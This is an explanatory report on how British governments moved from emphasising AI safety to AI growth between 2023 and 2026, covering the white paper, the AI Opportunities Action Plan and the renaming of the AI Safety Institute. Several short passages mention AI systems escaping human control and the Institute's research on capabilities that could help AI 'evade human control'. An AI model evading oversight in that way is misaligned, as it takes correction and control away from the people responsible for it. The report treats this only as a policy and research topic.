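# How governments of different parties moved from AI safety to AI growth, 2023 to 2026

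## What counts as demoting AI safety, and the starting point in 2023 and 2024

Between 2023 and early 2026, governments in Britain, the European Union and several other democracies changed their main goals for artificial intelligence policy. In 2023 ministers talked a great deal about the harm AI might do, but by 2025 they talked mostly about growth, investment and getting people to use the technology. This happened under governments of the left and right, mostly without disputes between parties. Whether safety lost priority, and if so whether left and right demoted it together, depends a good deal on what counts as demotion.

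Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a response to a public consultation, ties the term to "today's most advanced models", so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026.

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Some governments also count bias and misinformation as safety issues. When Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute (the Institute) in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

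AI security is narrower, covering the risks AI poses to national security and through crime, such as cyberattacks, weapons and fraud. Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, used the term this way in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). A year earlier, the government's glossary had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack. Counts of the word "security" across British documents therefore combine both meanings.

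Demotion, finally, is a fall in the priority that a government gives to safety relative to its other aims. It can show in five places:

- Words: how much of a speech or strategy names AI risks or measures against them, and whether that comes at the front or in an annex.
- Law: the duties that a parliament puts on companies, and the bills that ministers promise, postpone or drop.
- Money: budgets, staff and computing power for safety work.
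- Powers: what a public body can compel. It may be able to demand a model for testing, or it may have to ask nicely.
- Rank within government: how close the safety people are to decisions, and who can overrule them.

These five can change separately because different people control them and they move at different speeds. A prime minister can change the words in an afternoon, but a budget, once settled, tends to run for years. Passing a law takes parliamentary time, and changing powers usually requires a law. Rank can shift without an announcement. An institute might keep its name and budget while ministers stop asking for its advice, which would be a serious loss and almost impossible to see from outside. Or a government might drop "safety" from an institute's name and then hire more testers. Someone who read only the press releases would misjudge both cases. Words are the easiest of the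 five to change, so on their own they are the weakest evidence, though officials and companies do take cues from them.

### The British political calendar

Sunak became prime minister in late 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2024, Labour under Keir Starmer won a large majority, ending 14 years of Conservative rule. Starmer announced in June 2026 that he would resign after heavy losses in local elections, and Andy Burnham was the only candidate to succeed him as Labour leader (ABC News, *Andy Burnham to become UK's next prime minister*, 2026). Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Knox, *Andy Burnham appointed Britain's new prime minister*, 2026).

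Britain therefore changed its governing party once, in July 2024, and changed leader within a party once, in July 2026. If the two parties disagreed deeply about AI safety, policy should have changed sharply after the first change. A sharp change after the second would need another explanation, because the same party held the same majority.

### A white paper without a law

The UK's Conservative government published its plan for AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. It proposed no new law and no new regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and financial services, would each apply five principles to the uses of AI in their own field: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. A central team inside government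 would watch for risks that crossed sectors or fell between regulators.

The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to ask parliament later to require regulators to have "due regard" to them, but said they would drop the idea if the requirement proved unnecessary.

The white paper illustrates this approach with a fictional recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist job applicants. The software may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired in the past. Nobody regulates the AI model itself, but the equality and data protection regulators and the inspectorate for employment agencies write joint guidance on its use in hiring. The company follows this guidance and uses published technical standards to check for bias.

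That approach suits a shortlisting tool but fits a large language model badly, because thousands of different products may run on the same model. The UK government acknowledged that such models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but called specific action on them "premature". It raised the idea of tracking the computing power used in training, perhaps with compulsory reports for models above a certain size, but did not propose it. Existential risk from artificial general intelligence appeared in a box on risk assessment, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that the central team would monitor.

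Within months the tone had changed. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), describes two open letters from AI researchers and executives that spring, and a meeting in May between Sunak and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also describes how the £100 million taskforce that became the Institute began, at least partly, as a growth measure. Ministers had announced it largely to build British AI capability and encourage adoption. In June they turned it towards safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly against a race to build ever more powerful AI.

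Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023 was the high point of safety language. It covered chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and, in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity losing control of AI completely, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. Sunak said companies should not be "marking their own homework", so government would test their models itself. But he refused to "rush to regulate", partly because he favoured innovation in general and partly because it is hard to write sensible law for something that nobody fully understands.

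The speech also argued that a country that led the world in safe AI would attract more of the jobs and investment. That argument made safety attractive to a government short of growth. But ministers who value safety for the investment it brings have less reason to support it once investors seem to want something else.

A week later Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks. *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (Lloyd, 2023) reported that Sunak conceded there that binding rules would probably be necessary, but said that speed mattered more for now. The Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed to the mismatch between Britain's international work on future risks and its light regulation at home.

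### What the Conservatives conceded in February 2024

In its response to the consultation, the UK government went further and admitted that its regulator-led model might miss significant risks from frontier AI and leave the developers unaccountable. It illustrated the problem with another invented company, "Count Your Pennies Ltd", an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool, which then rejects a well-qualified applicant. The fault lies in a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased hiring records. Yet the law commonly puts the liability on the last firm in the chain, here the accountants, who can do the least about the fault.

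As a remedy, the government outlined binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose systems. The threshold for these requirements would combine the computing power used in training with tests of capability in risky areas. The requirements might cover transparency, risk management and corporate governance. Ministers wrote that all countries would need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured".

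They set no date, and the conditions for acting were demanding. Ministers would have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer adequate and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively. Finally, they would need to have identified targeted measures that would work, and be confident that the new rules would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

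It is difficult to see how a government could show all of this before something went wrong. The condition about voluntary commitments is especially difficult, because much of what the state knew about unreleased models depended on the companies' cooperation. The leading developers had pledged to give the Institute priority access to test models before release, but no law required them to. The UK government stated that the Institute "is not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe. If its staff found a dangerous capability, they would raise it with the developer and other parts of government.

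Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, objected to waiting. He told PoliticsHome, in *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, that a law takes a year or more to pass, about as long as ChatGPT had taken to go from a research niche to mass use. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, thought the EU was legislating before it knew what it needed. He would have sped up British regulation only if companies stopped complying or a gap in regulators' powers appeared. Clark was right that early rules carry a risk, since a compute threshold set in 2024 could easily have gone out of date. That risk is a reason to make thresholds adjustable, as the response proposed, but only a weak reason to have no duties at all.

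### Labour's complaint

Labour criticised Sunak for regulating AI too little. In November 2023 Kyle, then the shadow technology secretary, called him an "inaction man" who had warned of threats to "our way of life" and then declined to act. Lloyd reported that Labour promised to require companies to report before training models above a certain capability and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight.

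In the Commons in January 2024, Kyle made a more commercial complaint, that businesses were frustrated by uncertainty over regulation and the government had missed its own deadlines (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). After the February response he returned to safety, asking why Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe". Donelan replied that Britain already led the world and had the first institute doing pre-release testing (Parallel Parliament). In June, Kyle said that Labour would give the Institute a legal basis in an act of parliament (Davies, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, 2024). Labour's manifesto that summer promised binding rules for the leading developers.

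Labour and the Conservatives were divided on AI regulation, but less than the exchanges in the Commons suggest. Both had said that binding rules would come, and they disagreed about when. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) saw a division opening and expected Labour to intervene more. Debbie Heywood, also writing for Taylor Wessing, notes widespread rumours that the Conservatives themselves meant to legislate towards the end of their time in office, most likely on frontier models. The parties hardly differed on growth. Matt Rodda, a Labour spokesman on AI, criticised the February response for leaving Britain "lagging behind" on legislation. In the same statement, printed by PoliticsHome, he called AI fundamental to Labour's mission to grow the economy. Ritchie and colleagues judge that Labour's programme was no radical departure from the Conservative one.

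When Labour took office, AI safety was prominent in British speeches and had a well-funded institute, but no statute dealt with the development of frontier AI. Data protection law, equality law and the Online Safety Act of 2023 covered some uses of AI, but none of them required a company to tell the government that it was training a potentially dangerous model or to wait for approval before releasing it.

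British ministers had no existing duties to repeal, so a retreat there could mean failing to create the duties they had promised, speaking less about risk, cutting the Institute's money, letting its voluntary access to models lapse, or no longer listening to it. Much of the evidence in Britain is therefore about things that did not happen. The EU's AI Act was in force from August 2024, so a retreat there can also show up as delayed or deleted obligations.

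### Four readings of what came next

Some observers see a real demotion. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain turned away from AI safety in 2025 to align itself with new American priorities. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported experts' complaints that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards* (2025). But Full Fact objected mainly to the loss of work on bias and transparency, which a government could drop without doing less about weapons or loss of control. A real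 and general demotion should show in money, powers or rank as well as in words.

The new name may instead have been a relabelling of mostly unchanged work. Kyle told the committee that it better reflected the Institute's focus on serious risks, and the letter allowed for danger from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The Institute's budgets, staff and research can show whether this is so.

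A more forgiving explanation is that governments naturally move from studying the risks of AI to using it. In early 2024 the British government said its first problem with frontier AI was that it knew too little, and it built the Institute to supply that knowledge. Once that work was under way, ministers of any party would probably talk less about danger and more about hospitals and schools. But the Conservatives had also said that they would legislate once they understood the risks, and Labour had said that legislation need not wait that long. The more the government learned, the less this explanation could account for the continued lack of a bill.

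The last possibility is that ministers added growth as an aim and left safety policy unchanged. Heywood observes that the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the growth strategy Labour adopted in January 2025, plays down risk but still covers safety and regulation. Safety can take up less of the text while its budget stays the same. It is hard to tell whether that amounts to demotion when the two aims don't compete, since a government can pay for data centres and model testing at once. Its priorities become clear when it has to choose between them, for instance over a frontier AI bill that might put off American investors.

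## Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of winning the election in July 2024, the Labour government asked Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist, to work out how Britain could get the most from AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January. In the foreword, Kyle, by then technology secretary, describes commissioning it as "one of my first acts". Clifford had already advised Sunak on AI, and by the time the plan came out he was also Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities. A Conservative and a Labour prime minister thus had the same AI adviser, which is one reason to doubt that the turn to growth was partisan.

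### Computing projects cancelled and revived

Labour's first big decision on AI was to cut funding. In August 2024, ministers shelved two projects that the Conservatives had announced less than a year before: an £800 million supercomputer at Edinburgh University and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. A further £300 million for the Research Resource survived because the government had already distributed it, according to The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*. Edinburgh had already built a £31 million facility for its machine, Times Higher Education reported. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, defended the decision before a parliamentary committee that November, blaming the Conservatives for never allocating the money, according to Times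 Higher Education's *Kyle: Edinburgh supercomputer 'did not exist' without funding* (2024).

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a long New Statesman article, reports that the mood in government changed that same month, when Patrick Vallance, the science minister, brought Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to a cabinet meeting. Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, now described AI to Starmer's ministers as a source of growth and a way to run a faster, more productive state. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, told Dunn that ministers had spent a couple of months discovering how difficult their jobs were, and saw in AI "the way out of this problem". The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had estimated savings of £37 billion a year, and Kyle later spoke of £45 billion. Clifford had been more cautious, warning months earlier that finding any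 such savings would mean rebuilding parts of the state in a "hard and painful" way.

Dunn dates the government's commitment to AI from this meeting, but Kyle had commissioned the plan four months earlier, so the meeting more likely won over the rest of the cabinet. Most of Dunn's interviewees are anonymous, but Case spoke on the record. His account fits the August cuts, since ministers who had dropped computing projects to save money came to believe that AI would save them more. Dunn records no decision to do less about safety, and no argument about it.

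Labour went on to support AI growth more than its first AI budget decision had suggested. In the Spending Review of June 2025, Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, allocated £2 billion of new funding for AI while telling departments to make cuts, according to Dunn. By January 2026 the government had committed £750 million to a new national supercomputer linked to Edinburgh's computing centre, £50 million less than the sum it had shelved.

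### What Clifford recommended

The plan contains 50 recommendations in three parts. The first 30 deal with foundations (computing, data, skills and regulation), the next 19 with adoption, and the last one proposes a new unit to back British AI companies.

Clifford distinguished between computing that the state owns or allocates, privately owned data centres in Britain, and capacity in friendly countries. He wanted the state's share, the AI Research Resource, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030, and wrote of the need to "run to stand still". In the footnotes, he assumed that AI's computing needs would grow fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold over five years. On that assumption, Britain's public machines would still fall further behind those of the leading companies. He also assumed that a pound spent on chips in 2030 would buy eight times as much computing, so the expansion would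 cost far less than 20 times the money.

Most of the new capacity would have to be private, and the government meant to attract it with AI Growth Zones, where data centre developers get quicker planning decisions and better access to power. Clifford hoped the zones would bring investment to former industrial towns and coastal Scotland. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first site. The data centre there would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500.

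The National Data Library would make public datasets available to AI researchers and companies, starting with at least five. Clifford also wanted the library to influence which data the state collects, and to offer data together with computing time to attract researchers and start-ups to Britain.

The plan proposes that public services routinely look for useful AI tools, pilot them quickly and spread the ones that work. Its examples include tools for drafting lesson plans and reading chest scans. It puts the potential gain from AI across the economy at £400 billion by 2030, a figure from the study *Google's Impact in the UK*.

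The last and most interventionist recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies, find them sites and data, help them recruit abroad and introduce them to the security services. Clifford compared this with the work of Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies govern frontier AI. That influence could help safety, because a country with no stake in any frontier company has little say in how those companies behave. But ministers would have to use the stake for that purpose, and the mandate Clifford proposed for the unit was to maximise Britain's stake.

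### The recommendations on regulation, safety and assurance

Eight recommendations, numbers 23 to 30, come under the heading of regulation, safety and assurance. Assurance means checking that AI systems perform as claimed. Only two of the eight are mainly about preventing harm or detecting faults. Number 23 is for the government to keep supporting and expanding the Institute's research on testing models, on the foundations of safety and on society's resilience. Number 29 is for the government to invest in assurance tools, partly through a larger programme of safety grants from the Institute.

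Two of the other recommendations have little to do with safety. Number 24 would loosen copyright rules so that developers could more easily mine text and data to train models, and number 30 concerns the future of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research.

The remaining four recommendations are about regulators. Number 25 would pay for them to learn more about AI, which should help with both safety and growth. Under number 26, government departments would tell the regulators they sponsor to focus on "enabling safe AI innovation". Number 27 calls for more regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before the products meet all the usual rules.

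Under recommendation 28, which goes furthest, every regulator would publish an annual account of how it had enabled "innovation and growth driven by AI", with figures on how fast it issued guidance and made licensing decisions. Clifford did not ask regulators to report the harms they had prevented. If the reports were not enough, he suggested that ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials of AI products, overriding a sector's own rules. The body would take on liability for the risks, which would give it some reason to be careful, and Clifford proposed starting small. Still, its job would be to look for opportunities that regulators blocked, whereas the central team in the 2023 white paper was meant to watch for risks.

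Clifford also pointed to regulators' Growth Duty, an existing legal duty to consider economic growth. The white paper's five principles, the first of which was safety, were not legally binding. If the two conflicted, growth therefore had the stronger legal backing, although the laws governing a regulator's own sector, such as medicines law, might well settle the matter.

The plan covers frontier AI only briefly. Clifford called it "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models, and he wanted any rules to preserve the trust and collaboration the Institute had built. That condition is reasonable, since companies gave the Institute access to their models voluntarily, but it also lets them oppose any duty they dislike by arguing that it would damage the relationship.

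Clifford wrote that the government must protect people from "the most significant risks presented by AI", but did not name them. Sunak had listed them in public little more than a year earlier. In the plan's introduction, Clifford judged the risk of investing too little in AI to be much greater than the risk of investing too much.

Clifford had little reason to dwell on catastrophe in the plan, though, because ministers had asked him for growth policy and a separate institute was already working on safety. The government's actions on the plan are better evidence of its priorities.

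### The government's reply

Starmer endorsed the plan on the day it came out and promised to take its recommendations forward. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) shows that ministers agreed with 47 recommendations and partly agreed with two, one on a dataset of British media and one on visas. They neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation on copyright, noting only that they had launched a consultation.

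The government marked some recommendations "agree" while committing to less than Clifford had proposed. He had asked for a ten-year investment commitment on computing, but ministers offered a ten-year roadmap. He wanted to require all regulators to report on innovation, but the government would only ask those with significant AI activities to do so.

On frontier AI, ministers promised more than Clifford had asked for. They said they would consult on legislation to provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and to protect citizens from critical risks posed by the next generation of the most powerful models. They also intended to make the Institute a statutory body, as Kyle had promised before the election. They set a timetable of spring 2025 for this item. The Conservatives had never set a date for binding rules, so the growth plan of January 2025 left the British government formally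 closer to a frontier AI law than it had been under Sunak.

Critics noticed that the package as a whole put growth ahead of safety. *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, from the defence think tank RUSI, called this a significant shift in policy because safety and security no longer featured prominently. It argued that Labour had chosen to work on Britain's weaknesses in AI instead of building on the country's strong reputation for safety research. It acknowledged that the government had not abolished any of its safety work and had confirmed the Institute's importance, but raised concerns about the influence of Clifford, who was neither elected nor a civil servant. The Conservative response in City AM, *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*, complained instead about bureaucracy and vagueness, and asked for regulation to remain a last resort.

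The government's main defence was that people will not use a technology they distrust. Clifford himself argued that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, and that safety and assurance can drive growth. A year later ministers went further and called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) similarly argue in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that early access to powerful models helps both national security and the economy. They count more than 12,500 people working in a British assurance industry that has grown up around the Institute.

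The argument that safety work encourages adoption has some merit, but it supports some kinds of safety work much better than others. A hospital manager choosing an AI note-taker wants to know whether it makes mistakes, and assurance tools can help with that. Whether an unreleased model could help somebody build a biological weapon matters little to that purchase. If ministers justify safety policy as a way to increase adoption, they have a strong case for checking products for mistakes but a fairly weak one for testing unreleased models for weapons risks, unless they expect a disaster to turn the public against AI altogether.

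### One year on

The government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met in DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). techUK, the technology industry's trade body, found progress particularly notable in foundations such as planning for computing in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026). The law firm CMS noted that the government's online dashboard showed work on the copyright reform had yet to begin.

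| Promise of January 2025 | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Twentyfold growth in public computing by 2030 | £2 billion committed; Isambard-AI running in Bristol; a sixfold expansion in Cambridge due by spring |
| AI Growth Zones | Five designated; £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, on the government's figures |
| National Data Library | More than £100 million allocated; guidelines for datasets published |
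| Unit for British AI companies | Up to £500 million; next phase due in April 2026 |
| Regulators' reports on innovation | Regulators to publish plans, then report annually |
| Support for the Institute | £240 million; over 100 researchers; 30 frontier models tested |
| Assurance tools | £11 million innovation fund, opening in spring 2026 |
| Consultation on frontier AI legislation; a statutory Institute | No mention |

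The last row matters most. Safety was reasonably well funded. The Institute's £240 million is about an eighth of the sum for computing, but supercomputers cost far more than teams of testers, so the ratio is little guide to priorities. Regulators fared worse, with a total of £12.5 million from two funds, one of them specifically for AI expertise. That is not much for the bodies that British policy has relied on since 2023 to deal with most of the harm AI might do.

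The government missed its spring 2025 date on legislation, and its own progress report, a year after the promise, mentioned neither the consultation nor the Institute's statutory footing. A tally of recommendations can't easily show this, because Recommendation 23 was to support the Institute, and the promise of legislation came in the government's reply. Ministers could therefore support the Institute generously and count the recommendation as met without introducing a bill.

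The growth record also looks weaker on closer inspection. The government assesses its own progress. *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, in The Stack, notes that a data team in Number 10, the prime minister's office, built the dashboard. When the plan came out, the government already listed Isambard-AI, one of the achievements on the dashboard, as about to open. The government can designate a Growth Zone with an announcement, but building a data centre requires land and a great deal of electricity.

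Ministers said in September 2025 that the zone in North East England was set to attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned from a freedom of information request that no investor had committed this money. The figure was the department's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and ten large data centres in the region had obtained planning permission six months before the zone existed. EuropeanPowell, a Substack writer, advised on that research and so is not a neutral reporter of it. But Cavanaugh and Singer also found in July 2026 that the promise of jobs and investment in the North East had not been fulfilled. They add that the government admits some data centre projects face 15-year waits for a grid connection.

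In *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, Critch and Luke (2025), two political economists at the University of Manchester, see the plan as the latest in nearly a decade of ambitious but short-lived AI strategies, which began under Theresa May's Conservative government. They accuse Labour of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating political problems as if computing could solve them. In a shorter version, *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, they list obstacles Labour faces. Britain has only about 3 percent of the world's computing capacity, and its electricity is expensive. Much public data sits in outdated IT systems. The companies that already use AI cluster in London and the South East, so faster adoption could widen regional gaps.

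If Conservative governments had been promoting AI for growth since May's time, as Critch and Luke's history describes, then Sunak's emphasis on safety in 2023 was the exception, and Labour partly returned to the earlier approach. This interpretation has limits, because Sunak's government also set up the Institute, which Labour kept and funded.

By early 2026, the Institute's testing programme was one of the plan's more concrete results. The growth programme had far more money and a longer list of actions, but much of it was waiting for electricity. Ministers had not yet published the consultation needed for the promised law.

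### The plan under Burnham

On 24 July 2026, within a week of taking office, Burnham set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance and gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at cabinet. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), puts the Taskforce in charge of the government's AI strategy and of adoption across the public sector, with a remit to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity". Shortly before he took office, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) had suggested that he might be less vocal on technology than Starmer.

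Responsibility for the Institute also moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This raised the Institute's rank, since its safety testers were now closer to the prime minister than they had been in a department. It also placed them alongside a larger political project whose stated purpose was growth. The announcement has one sentence on the move and nothing on who would prevail if the two disagreed.

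Burnham's ministers kept most of the plan going. The government had published adoption plans from its industry "AI champions", another of Clifford's ideas, in June 2026, and it updated them in November (Cabinet Office, *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans*, 2026). In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which had started in April with £500 million, and an additional £120 million for the Institute. When reporters asked about data centres in November, the growth minister said they would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, 2026).

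The aim of making Britain an "AI maker" was in more trouble. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that a power shortage might delay the machine. A critic in the New Statesman complained that the government was unclear about what "sovereignty" in AI meant. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, urged ministers to draw up a plan for AI sovereignty. It warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer", as Daws' *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (2026) put it. Clifford had given much the same warning 21 months earlier.

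## The British institute that went from AI Safety to AI Security

If the British government has demoted AI safety, the change should be easiest to detect at the Institute, because it has its own name, staff and budget. Keir Starmer's government changed the Institute's name in February 2025, 15 months after Rishi Sunak founded it.

### From taskforce to institute

Sunak turned Ian Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government wrote in the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that both "AI safety and security are in scope". Ministers wanted the Institute to study the most advanced models, including open-source ones, and to gather evidence that Britain and other countries could use to make policy.

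Security was therefore part of the Institute's work from the beginning, as were bias and misinformation. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) points out that the Institute had invited grant applications on the last two, including the manipulation of public opinion by AI and bias in systems used by transport and emergency services.

### What Kyle added and what he removed

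Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after the AI summit in Paris. The title of the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presents security as a means to growth. Ten days later Kyle explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and in a written statement to parliament.

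The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes that AI makes easier. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The government already planned to make it illegal to own AI tools designed for that purpose.

The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. Although the press release makes the partnership sound new, Kyle wrote in his letter that the two bodies already "collaborate closely" on the dual-use capabilities of advanced AI, meaning scientific abilities with both peaceful and military uses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research were also to be partners.

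The written statement *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) also gave the Institute a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and said that Britain needed to scrutinise everyone else's models as well, presumably with Chinese developers in mind. Open-source models had been in the Institute's remit from the start, so this was a smaller change than it appeared.

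Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. "Freedom of speech" seems to be his less friendly name for work on misinformation, which Sunak had mentioned. Kyle told Onwurah that his department would instead deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

Ministers and officials were reluctant to call this a change. Kyle promised in the press release that the Institute's work "won't change", and in his statement he described its remaining subjects as "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth, who still chaired the Institute, said its focus had been on security from the start. These assurances were broadly fair about the main research programme but wrong about the remit, because Kyle had removed bias and misinformation, which Sunak had given the Institute to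 study.

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services. The new Sovereign AI unit arranged the deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he hoped Claude would help government agencies and promised to keep working with the Institute on testing. Britain wanted Anthropic as a supplier while also relying on the company's permission to examine its models.

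### What happened to work on loss of control

Meyer concluded that the renamed Institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". That was a reasonable reading of the press release, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse but did not mention humans losing control of AI. Kyle did raise the subject in his letter and statement, near the end of both. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said Britain should not ignore these risks, but he described them as future ones.

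The Institute's later work is better evidence than either text. After the renaming, Hogarth called alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and human oversight "key open questions in technical AI safety", according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund would pay outside researchers to work on both. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government minister in the Lords, listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the Institute's subjects, alongside cyber and chemical-biological risks (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

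The Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Institute's researchers had found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments. No model had spontaneously behaved harmfully in their tests.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was more specific in two answers in March 2026. In one, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he noted that many experts take the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously. In the other, also on Parallel Parliament, he said the Institute was researching capabilities that could help AI "evade human control".

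The announcement therefore left out loss of control, but the research programme still included it. It is less clear what share of the work dealt with loss of control before and after February 2025.

### Money, staff and tests

If the government had weakened the Institute, its funding, staff or testing should have fallen after the renaming. DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026) gives the number of models tested and technical staff. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a slightly earlier count of models, and the AI Security Institute's website gives a total for research grants. The funding figures come from Ritchie and colleagues, the government's January 2026 progress report on the Action Plan, and the Treasury.

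| Year | Money promised | Technical staff | Models tested | Research grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce: Ritchie and colleagues | – | – | – |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | Over 30 since November 2023: techUK, December | – |
| 2026 | £240 million: DSIT's progress report, January; another £120 million: HM Treasury, October | Over 100 in the year to March: DSIT | More than 30 in the year to March's report: DSIT | More than £15 million in all: AI Security Institute, undated |

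No column in the table has a continuous series. The row for 2024, the last full year under the old name, is empty, so the table doesn't allow a proper comparison of the Institute before and after the name change. The £100 million went to a taskforce with a broader purpose, and neither that sum nor the £240 million is what the Institute spent in any one year. The grants figure is a total with no starting date.

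The count of models is also a running total. It stood at about 30 in December 2025, in January 2026 and in the annual report, possibly because officials kept repeating a rounded number. It doesn't show whether testing sped up after the renaming. Because a running total can't fall, it also doesn't reflect models that the Institute never got to see. Better measures would be the share of the most capable models that the Institute tested before release and how long it had with each one.

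The table is still enough to rule out the possibility that the government was quietly winding the Institute down. The government let it grow to over 100 technical staff and then promised more money, including the new funding of autumn 2026. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's judgement that the Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The Cabinet Office has made a similar claim, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

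DSIT's annual report makes the Institute look less important to its own department. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, wrote in her opening statement about AI Growth Zones, the Sovereign AI fund, skills and children's safety online, but did not mention the Institute. Her most senior official discussed it at some length.

DSIT put the Institute under the third of its four aims, "technology you can trust". The only indicator the department tracked for that aim was the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content or behaviour online. The ten principal risks to its work that DSIT listed at the end of March 2026 did not include losing access to frontier models.

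### A turn to defence, or a sharper focus

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, thought the defence partnership marked a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She worried that such systems are a security risk, because attackers can exploit flaws in them or extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the Institute might investigate this, but warned against superficial checks that would give the systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She also wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry.

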